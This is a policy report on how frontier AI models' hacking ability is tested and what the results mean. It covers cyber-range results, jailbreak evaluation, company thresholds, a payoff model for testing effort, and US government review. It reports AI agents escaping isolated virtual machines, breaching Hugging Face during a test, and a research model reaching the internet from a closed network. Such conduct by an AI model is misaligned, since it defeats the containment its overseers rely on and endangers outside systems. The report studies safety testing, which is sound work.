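# White-hat incentives for testing the hacking ability of frontier language models

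## What is tested, and who does the testing

Frontier language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They read and write computer code, and by 2026 the best of them can use ordinary hacking tools to search a program for a security flaw, write an exploit and run it. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the flaw to make a system do something its owner did not allow. People have done this work for decades. A white hat is someone who does it with permission, or in good faith, so that the owner can fix the flaws.

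*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes the fairly settled routine that white hats follow, then examines how AI has affected it. The finder discovers a flaw, proves that it is real, usually by triggering it, and reports it to whoever maintains the software. The maintainer writes and releases a fix. By custom, the finder withholds the details for a fixed period, commonly 90 days. A flaw the maintainer does not yet know about is called a zero-day because defenders have had zero days to prepare. Many companies also run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a valid flaw under stated rules.

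Lbath and colleagues find that by October 2025, AI agents could discover, prove and patch flaws in real software without human help, and that the number of publicly disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026. Neither the time from report to fix nor the time from disclosure to attack had noticeably changed. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, but its findings matter for interpreting test scores, because ability has so far risen much faster than its visible effects.

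### What an "AI bug bounty" might pay for

People use "AI bug bounty" for quite different kinds of reward. A bounty may pay someone for showing how well a model can hack, for persuading a model to help with an attack it should have refused, or for finding a security flaw in the company's own servers.

In a capability evaluation of hacking, testers try to find out what a model can do when it tries, with refusals and filters removed as far as possible. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports that two OpenAI models took control of a simulated company network whose builders had not planted any route for an attacker. This result describes the models' ability, which nobody can patch. OpenAI can use it to decide how tightly to guard the models, and anyone who runs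 a network can use it to reassess their risks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

Safeguards limit the public's access to that ability. A company trains its model to refuse harmful requests and adds classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers they judge harmful. In a safeguard evaluation, testers look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past these defences. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which the UK's science and technology department published in December 2025, reports that safeguards have improved. AISI's testers needed minutes to find a universal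 jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in the next, roughly a 40-fold rise. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. Finding a jailbreak helps the company directly, because the company can then fix the weakness. OpenAI, for instance, re-tests GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. The public benefits too, provided testers tell the company about a jailbreak before anyone else learns the method.

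A model's safeguards can be strong or weak regardless of how well it hacks. Jailbreaking a model that hacks badly does little damage, at least through hacking. A careless tester may mistake a model that hacks very well but refuses nearly every request for an incompetent one.

The company's own software is the most conventional target. AI companies run websites, user accounts and cloud servers like anyone else, and a flaw there may have nothing to do with how a model behaves. AISI describes an example, though not from an AI company's bounty. A misconfiguration in a cloud set-up let an ordinary user reach other users' workloads and data through five chained steps, with no action by the victims. The owner can repair such a flaw, which makes users safer. A language model found this one for under £150 in tokens (the short chunks of text in which companies meter a model's use). AISI ran several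 models on the same problem to compare them, so the exercise tested both the cloud set-up and the models, which may be one reason people confuse the two kinds of test.

The difference between testing a model's hacking ability and looking for security flaws matters once someone offers money for the work. An ordinary bounty hunter is paid for reporting a flaw that a company can fix. Someone who shows that a model hacks better than its maker thought hasn't found a flaw to fix, and may have given the maker a reason to delay a release.

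### One evaluation run, step by step

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual test formats. A knowledge benchmark is a quiz. An uplift study measures how much better people perform with a model's help. The two formats that matter most here are capture the flag (CTF) and the cyber range. CTF is a hacking contest in which solving a challenge reveals a secret string that proves success. A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model can attempt a whole attack without touching real systems.

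In AISI's range "The Last Ones", for example, the model must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database on an imitation corporate network. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the network has four subnetworks and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish the task.

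A language model only produces text, so the testers connect it to tools. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a simple agent in which the model reasons about what to do, issues a command, reads the output and repeats. The agent works in Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with standard hacking tools. It can use up to 100 million tokens, and because no model can process that much text at once, the surrounding software condenses the earlier part of the record.

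Testers score a model by how far it gets through the range's 32 steps, which are grouped into nine milestones and run from surveying the network through stealing passwords and moving between machines to taking the data. They repeat the test from the beginning because the same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that, in ten attempts, Anthropic's model finished the range three times and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps, and no earlier model had ever finished the range.

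The counting method makes a similar difference in CTF tests. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave an early-2025 Gemini model 50 new challenges and ran it 1,270 times, or about 25 times per challenge. The model solved 12 challenges (24%) at least once and succeeded in 209 runs (16%). The first figure is closer to what an attacker could achieve, since an attacker who can keep retrying needs only one success.

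A score also depends on the tools and budget the model is given. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, through better tools, instructions, extra training or more computing time. AISI found that models got further through The Last Ones as it allowed them more tokens, right up to the limit it set. On its collection of shorter tasks, it allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this understates their ability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks under the cap. When AISI removed the cap, the model solved the sixth every time as well. A low score may therefore mean that the model is weak, that the test gave it too few resources, or that it refused the task, since a refusal usually counts as a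 failure.

### Where ability stands

Range results changed quickly in 2026. AISI's May figures come from a later version of the same Mythos Preview model and cover a second range, Cooling Tower. Mathur reports the December run counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| AISI's report | Model | Range | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
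| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The improvement on The Last Ones between April and May, from 3 successes in 10 attempts to 6 in 10, could by itself be luck. With only ten attempts, a standard 95% interval runs from about 11% to 60% for the first result and from about 31% to 83% for the second. Luck is a less likely explanation because the newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. The December jump from none to all is large enough that this caution is unnecessary.

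The implications of the December result for real networks are harder to judge. The Last Ones had planted weaknesses and no defenders. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines and a separate workstation for administrators, and the agents had to obtain the stored form of one administrator's password without hints. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. But Help Net Security also reports AISI's many caveats. No security staff watched the network, some Windows protections were off, and a set-up error let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant them to work their way towards. AISI also tested versions without the safeguards that apply to public users. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided, but he warned against reading the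 test as proof that they could beat a capable security team.

OpenAI had itself already rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OODA Loop quotes OpenAI's September 2026 description of Astra as "the first model we are designating at this level". OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of all severities in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

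*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing firm Irregular, reports that the model averaged 100% success on individual tasks in both network attack and finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% respectively for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular nonetheless saw no successful attack on "fully hardened targets". How this compares with other testers' results depends on what each counts as hardened, and Irregular presumably required more than a network with no one monitoring it. On evasion, or avoiding detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. The Last Ones tests this skill least, because models aren't penalized there for setting off alarms.

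### Why the tests wear out

Cybench is a widely used public set of hacking challenges. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the success rate on it rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Once the best models all score near the top, the test can no longer distinguish between them or measure further progress, and researchers call it saturated.

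Some of the rise in scores may come from memorized answers, because solutions to public challenges circulate online and end up in the text that models learn from. Irregular keeps a set of private tasks for this reason, and scores rose on those too. Models almost never solved the hardest ones until mid-2025, but by late autumn they succeeded about 60% of the time. Memorization can't explain much of that increase, though Irregular acknowledges that better tools around the models explain part of it.

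By July 2026, the complaint that hacking tests had become too easy was widespread. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the testing company Armadin, said that his firm's agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and that the firm had concluded by the end of 2025 that these benchmarks were "useless". Armadin and Irregular both sell testing, which may give them a reason to criticize free alternatives, but AISI has the same problem and sells nothing. Without its token cap, models succeed so often on its shorter tasks that it cannot calculate how long a task they can handle.

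Harder tests become obsolete sooner than their builders hope. AISI spent five months on its Zero Energy test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try, and its fastest run used about $50 in tokens. Someone has to keep paying skilled people to build replacements. Keeping a test secret makes it useful for longer, but outsiders then have to trust the score.

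### Who tests

Company staff are the best placed to measure a model's ability because they see it first and can run it without its safeguards. But their employer has a stake in the results, so companies also hire outside specialists such as Irregular, which works with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments. Among the government institutes covered in this report, AISI publishes the most detailed results, and it has had access to unreleased versions and to models with their cyber safeguards off. Axios reported that US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for assessing frontier models.

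Academics often need a company's cooperation. HSToday's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show How AI Can Autonomously Hack Enterprise Networks* describes a team led by the doctoral student Brian Singer that worked with Anthropic. The team recreated a corporate network modeled on the 2017 breach at Equifax, the American credit bureau.

Independent researchers usually have no contract and use the same product that any customer can buy, including its refusals and classifiers. This is the right version for testing safeguards, but it makes the underlying model's abilities harder to measure, and skill only partly makes up for that.

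## What a company gains and loses by measuring its model's hacking ability

A company that has trained a new model decides whether to test the model's hacking ability, how hard to test it and what to publish. Testing hard mostly means putting more effort into elicitation before accepting a low score. These decisions are separate, so a company might test thoroughly in private and publish only one flattering number, or publish a long report on tests that had little chance of finding anything.

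### A simple model of the payoff

Suppose that the model really does have a dangerous ability and that the company doesn't know it yet. Five quantities matter:

- *q(e)* is the chance that testing with effort *e* reveals the ability.
- *L* is the harm or liability that the company itself would bear if the ability went unnoticed.
- *M* is the commercial value of a demonstrated ability.
- *S* is the cost of the safeguards, delay and lost sales that follow a discovery.
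- *k(e)* is the cost of the testing.

If the tests find the ability, the company gains M and pays S. If they miss it, the company bears L. The expected payoff is therefore

q(e)(M − S) − (1 − q(e))L − k(e),

which rearranges to q(e)(L + M − S) − L − k(e). A little more effort raises the chance of discovery by q′(e) and the bill by k′(e), so more testing pays as long as

q′(e)(L + M − S) > k′(e).

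In an invented example, two companies face the same tests. Company A would lose $60 million by missing the ability (L), earn $50 million by demonstrating it (M) and pay $40 million for safeguards and delay (S), so L + M − S is $70 million. For company B, L is $20 million, M is $30 million and S is $90 million, so the result is −$40 million.

| Step up in effort (invented figures) | Added chance of discovery | Added cost | Added benefit, company A | Added benefit, company B |
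|---|---|---|---|---|
| None to light | 40 points | $1m | $28m | −$16m |
| Light to serious | 30 points | $3m | $21m | −$12m |
| Serious to exhaustive | 15 points | $8m | $10.5m | −$6m |

Company A should complete every step of testing, since even the last one brings in more than it costs. Company B loses money at every step and would still lose if the tests were free, so it does best by not testing. In a middle case, company A's S rises to $90 million, which lowers L + M − S to $20 million, and the last step would bring in $3 million but cost $8 million. The company would then test seriously but stop early, which is much harder for an outsider to spot than a refusal to test.

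If the company is unsure whether its model has the ability, every benefit and loss in the table shrinks in proportion, but none changes sign. A bigger simplification is that L covers only what the company itself pays. The table would look the same even if company B's model could do $500 million of damage to other people.

Outside testers change how much a company gains by finding the ability first. Suppose that when the company misses the ability, there is a probability r that outsiders find it before anyone misuses it. The company then still pays S and gains M, but also loses R to embarrassment. The value of finding the ability first becomes (1 − r)(L + M − S) + rR. If R is a made-up $20 million, company B gains from its own discovery only if r is above two thirds.

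M depends mostly on publication, because buyers have to hear about the ability. S follows, at least on paper, from the discovery itself, but a company that doesn't publish can more easily skimp on safeguards because nobody outside knows what it found. Companies are therefore tempted to publish results that help sales and stay vague about results that would oblige them to act.

### What crossing a threshold triggers

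Much of S comes from the companies' own promises. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares those promises. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each member has published a framework with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company's policy requires further steps.

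OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. A Critical model, as OpenAI later classified GPT-6 Astra, also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Reaching Critical therefore burdens the company far more, because the safeguards also apply to research that customers never see.

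Anthropic's cyber threshold, as the Forum recorded it in January 2026, covers a model that can "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks. Anthropic has changed what its policy requires when a model reaches a threshold. GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version matched levels of ability to required safeguards, and that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic replaced that scheme on 24 February 2026, eleven days after the Forum published its comparison. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has chapters on a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review of those reports. The old scheme may never have closely linked cyber abilities to safeguards, since Jackson, Raman and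 colleagues (2026) compared the industry's thresholds in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* and listed no risk level beside Anthropic's.

Google DeepMind has a single threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". As in the other frameworks, reaching the threshold calls for further safeguards, and the company decides how much help is enough.

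All of them share that vagueness. The Forum concedes that developers must use their own judgement about what "significant" help means, that they have little agreement on what counts as a well-secured target, and that it is unclear what combination of evidence proves that a model has crossed a line. These admissions carry some weight because the Forum is the companies' own association. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, points out that OpenAI defines its High threshold by automation, so the threshold could miss a model that makes human hackers far more productive well before it automates anything.

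OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, when it gave GPT-5.3-Codex the rating as a precaution, without claiming proof that the model met the definition. This matters in the payoff model because a company that applies safeguards whenever it cannot rule an ability out no longer avoids S by testing weakly. Thorough testing, on the other hand, might show that a weaker model doesn't need the safeguards. Company B would then have a reason to test, although it would also be the one deciding when an ability can't be ruled out.

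### What the Astra rating cost OpenAI

OpenAI's handling of Astra gives the best public view of S. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in the unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

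Eleven days later, a significant number of those workloads were still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security standards. The company estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use being monitored, though this varied widely by type of work.

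Some of the cost was in sales. When OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, it said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It planned to offer the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers first. Ordinary customers would get a model whose safety checks might interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

Not all of this resulted from the measurement. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August that summer, and it paused some training for two weeks because its agents had breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI attributes the slowdown to both the breach and the Astra results. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) likewise cites both as background to the company's decision to rewrite its framework.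 The stricter controls on Astra and the wider monitoring of it follow most directly from the rating. OpenAI's statements don't give a dollar cost for them.

Compared with that, k(e) looks small. A typical run on AISI's hardest network cost less than $200. Using a later model, GPT-6 Cyber, to look for flaws in Linux cost OpenAI $1.2 million, according to TechCrunch, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Skilled staff and new test networks cost more than computing time, but they are unlikely to cost as much as delaying a flagship model. If companies hold back from testing, the price of the tests is probably not the reason. A fuller account of k(e) would include the risk that a test gets out of hand, which the Hugging Face breach suggests can cost more than the tests themselves.

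Government rules, such as the US Executive Order 14409, can add to S from outside.

### What a demonstrated ability is worth

In November 2026 OpenAI turned the same kind of ability into a product when it began offering GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist hacking model, to a few vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI claimed at launch that the model had found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity, and had produced working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. ANI's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that OpenAI said security teams at organizations including Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were already using the model.

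Those numbers measure capability. The 948 working exploits would alarm a safety team, but they would also lead a buyer who runs a security department to ask for access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that Mozilla's Brian Grinstead called the model "world-class" for cyberdefence. An OpenAI researcher said that the company was searching open-source software for flaws free of charge, so part of M is goodwill rather than revenue.

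GPT-6 Cyber also suggests that S falls after a company first crosses a threshold. By November OpenAI had built the monitoring, secure test environments and customer vetting that Astra required, and a second Critical model could reuse much of this. If so, a company has the most reason to avoid a threshold just before crossing it for the first time.

A company can also gain publicity, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 it announced that the model was too good at hacking for general release, and it gave selected organizations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software first. In *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropics Mythos AI model overstated*, Vicens reported for Reuters that officials in several countries met with banks to assess the risks and that the White House was weighing rules on the release of new models.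 Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* argues that the publicity helps a company that wants to sell to large firms and governments.

S and M are hard to separate here because holding the model back was itself the publicity. The restriction cost Anthropic less than it might seem. Vicens reports that demands on computing power also limited access to Mythos, so Anthropic may not have been able to serve the general public anyway. But the company did commit up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing. Nobody has shown how many sales the announcement brought in, and M remains the hardest term to estimate.

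### What a company loses by missing the ability

A model that can break into computers is a risk to its developer first, because the developer runs it on its own network before releasing it. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber and other models to attack its own systems in controlled tests. Help Net Security reports that the agents combined several flaws to escape isolated virtual machines and run code on the host computers. OpenAI then patched software and tightened its network restrictions. A company that hadn't measured this ability would have kept relying on the virtual machines to contain its models.

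Misplaced trust has led to stoppages at OpenAI. The company paused for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, describes a separate 11-day halt to training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access on 20 September from a network that was supposed to be closed. Reputation also suffers, as Axios reported that OpenAI and its rivals faced increased scrutiny after their models escaped from test environments.

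Even so, L can stay small while the total harm is large. Jackson and colleagues retell a case from early 2025 in which a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations in a month, demanding ransoms of up to $500,000. The company that built the agent had to investigate the abuse and got some bad press. A company weighing its own L would count only those losses, not the victims'. Liability law could narrow the gap between L and the total harm by making the company pay for more of the damage.

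Measuring also protects nobody unless the company acts on the result. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, so it already knew that its mid-2026 models were strong hackers, but the Hugging Face breach still happened. The payoff model assumes that discovery removes L entirely, so it overstates the benefit of testing.

### Do companies test too weakly?

The first reason for suspicion is that the same company sets the threshold, designs the tests, decides how much effort to put into them and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have no standard method of elicitation, which makes their results hard to compare. Jackson and colleagues argue that tests often underestimate what a determined attacker could do by combining a model with existing tools. AISI's token limits held down some scores, which shows how easily tests can underestimate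 a model. A company that wanted a low score would only need to stop testing early, and it could describe the cutoff as a budget limit.

At least one threshold has also become harder to check. An early version of OpenAI's framework suggested that a model might count as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people doing key hacking tasks, which an outsider could test. OpenAI later dropped this number, and Jackson and colleagues could find no explanation. The company may have had a decent reason, since productivity studies are slow and their results depend on who takes part, but the replacement leaves more to judgement.

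Some companies have not set a cyber threshold. When Jackson and colleagues compared the frameworks, xAI had no cyber threshold and relied on a "basic refusal policy", while Nvidia and Cohere acknowledged cyber risk without defining a threshold. Alibaba and DeepSeek had published no framework. A company without a threshold has a lower S, and so less reason to avoid finding out what its model can do, but it also hasn't committed to act on what it finds.

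OpenAI's testing of Astra is its best evidence that it isn't trying to stay under a threshold. The company announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out Critical ability, one day after reaching that conclusion, and it kept testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so its staff built a new set of 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine. During those tests, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser, where it built a complete attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. For the published results on these benchmarks, OpenAI used a version with looser restrictions than the public one.

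The episode is strong evidence against the claim that OpenAI was avoiding the Critical rating in 2026. It is weaker evidence about other companies, or about OpenAI in calmer times, because the announcement came weeks after the Hugging Face breach, when being caught would have been unusually damaging. In the notation above, r and R had both risen. No evidence so far shows a company choosing weak tests to stay below a cyber threshold. This is only slightly reassuring, because a company that stopped testing early would leave few traces, and companies have an incentive to do so wherever S is large.

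A cynic could accept every fact about Astra and still conclude that OpenAI admitted to the hacking ability because it had become worth selling.

### Do companies exaggerate?

Critics have made specific complaints about Mythos Preview, the test case for this suspicion. Anthropic claimed "thousands" of high-severity vulnerabilities, but Tom's Hardware points out that the company extrapolated from 198 reports that its contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in about 90% of those cases. Anthropic also showcased a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing library, but by its own account the flaw was not critical and would be hard to exploit.

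The most damaging figure concerns Firefox. Ta Nea's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek newspaper's account of the sceptics' arguments, reports that Mythos Preview achieved full code execution in 72.4% of attempts on flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine. Without two of those flaws, the rate drops to about 4%, so nearly all of the success came from exploiting the same two flaws repeatedly. That ability is still worrying for anybody running a browser with either flaw, but it is much narrower than the 72.4% rate suggests.

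Anthropic spent nearly $20,000 to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher known for helping to stop the WannaCry attack of 2017, argued that few people had any reason to look for such flaws, because OpenBSD has about 0.1% of the market and no bug bounty. Finding the flaw is therefore weaker evidence of skill than its age implies. Hutchins also called the flaw unexploitable, which seems too strong if, as Financial Express' *Claude Mythos overhyped?* describes, it lets an outsider crash the machine.

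Other objections concern access and motive. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI security specialist, complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and that the published results left the role of human helpers unclear, according to Financial Express, which cites the scientist Gary Marcus. *Claude Mythos Probably Isn't What You Think It Is*, from the commentator's newsletter Planet Earth and Beyond, notes that the announcement came amid bad press about another Anthropic product and plans for a stock-market listing, but concedes that the timing isn't proof.

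In Anthropic's defense, the company itself published the 4% figure, the modest rating of the FFmpeg flaw and the number of manual reviews that its critics cited. It withheld details of many unfixed flaws, as white hats customarily do, though this also makes its claims hard to check. Outsiders also tested the model, including AISI, which had no product to sell and produced its results in April.

The most careful independent check is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Epoch separates finding a flaw from writing an exploit for it. For exploits, it combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Part of the evidence that had led some people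 to consider the two models equal came from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and part came from benchmarks on which both models were near the maximum score. One weakness of Epoch's index is that Anthropic or OpenAI designed and ran several of the tests themselves. However, AISI's results, which were among the larger contributors to the jump, support the same conclusion.

The evidence of a leap in finding flaws is much less clear. Across 21 large organizations, serious vulnerability reports in May 2026 exceeded the 2025 baseline by 262%, but the $100 million in credits could explain part of that increase. Organizations that suddenly spend far more on searching will find more flaws, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same ones. The best natural experiment is curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool whose maintainers had already used several AI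 scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

Epoch also mentions AISLE, a security start-up, which claims that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is weaker evidence than critics took it for, because recognizing a flaw someone else has already found is easier than finding it in a whole operating system. Epoch thinks earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage came more from raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Practitioners told Vicens something similar. One researcher with early access said that AI had been finding more bugs than anyone could handle "for months if not years", and that the hard part was confirming and fixing them.

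The charge of exaggeration is fair for the count of flaws and for the impression that finding them was new, but not for exploit writing, where the advance was real and large. Companies would settle most of the remaining dispute if they reported what an older model achieves on the same code with the same budget. OpenAI came close in November, when it reported that GPT-6 Cyber produced 948 working exploits on a Linux testing system and GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 on the same system. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and the comparison again measured exploit writing, the skill for which outsiders already had good evidence.

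## Government rules that attach consequences to the measurement

A government can require a company to test its model's hacking ability, require it to publish the results, or impose a burden on any model that scores high. A duty to test doesn't determine how hard the company tries, so a company that fears the result can comply with a low-effort test that stops early. A duty to publish lets outsiders compare the company's score with their own, which makes reporting a suspiciously low score riskier, and it also gives the company a chance to advertise.

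Placing a burden on companies whose models score high on hacking tests can discourage thorough testing, because it raises S, the cost of a discovery in the payoff model. If a rule added $65 million to S, company A in that model would stop after light testing. The government could cancel this effect by charging the company just as much for missing a hacking ability, but this works only if someone else is likely to find what the company missed. Alternatively, it could tie the burden to something that testing can't change, such as the computing power used to train the language model.

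### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a review of models with advanced hacking ability. The main agencies are the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying; and CISA, which defends civilian government networks.

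The review starts with a classified benchmark of cyber ability and a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, the NSA director decides whether a model qualifies. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its model scored.

The rest is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, which the developer can help choose. Press reports often describe the 30 days as running up to public release, which may come well after the partners get the model. The order also rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory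 licence.

According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, an earlier draft would have set the period at 90 days, but Trump rejected that draft hours before a planned signing. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the shorter period let companies take part without delaying their releases. If he is right, the review itself adds little to S. The label might even attract customers, because the order tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate.

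Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that a company can decline to join the programme but can't refuse the label. The order does allow this, but the NSA can hardly benchmark an unreleased model without its developer's help, and the order doesn't compel developers to hand over their models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part.

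### What the White House finished and what it withheld

On 3 August, a White House official said that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline" of 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. It also reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News also obtained confirmation, but no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The official's statement was about the framework and doesn't establish that the NSA's benchmark was also ready.

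The order classifies the benchmarking process, and Axios reports that the threshold is also classified. Neither restriction covers the framework, which the White House chose not to publish. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went through it on 4 August with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The officials didn't let anyone photograph the document, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September, reports that the companies were essentially working from memory.

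The public knows the framework's contents only from unnamed people at those meetings, whose account appears in an earlier article, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August. A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the government's review, the model is kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

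The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. This is an odd gap for a cyber rule, because by 2026 the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the frontier at hacking, and nobody can withdraw one after release. The exclusion also gives a developer that wants to avoid the label a perverse incentive to release its model openly.

The document was still unpublished on 13 October. That day, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that outsiders couldn't answer, including which models the document covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

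### What a secret benchmark does to incentives

There is a good technical reason to keep the test tasks secret, since a company can't train its model to do well on, or to fail, particular tasks it has never seen. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that detailed public benchmarks could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems.

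But outsiders then cannot check the result. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. Even a developer's own engineers may not learn the result if they lack security clearances. AISI disclosed the set-up error in its Zero Energy test, so readers could discount the scores, but hardly anyone would find out if the NSA made a similar mistake.

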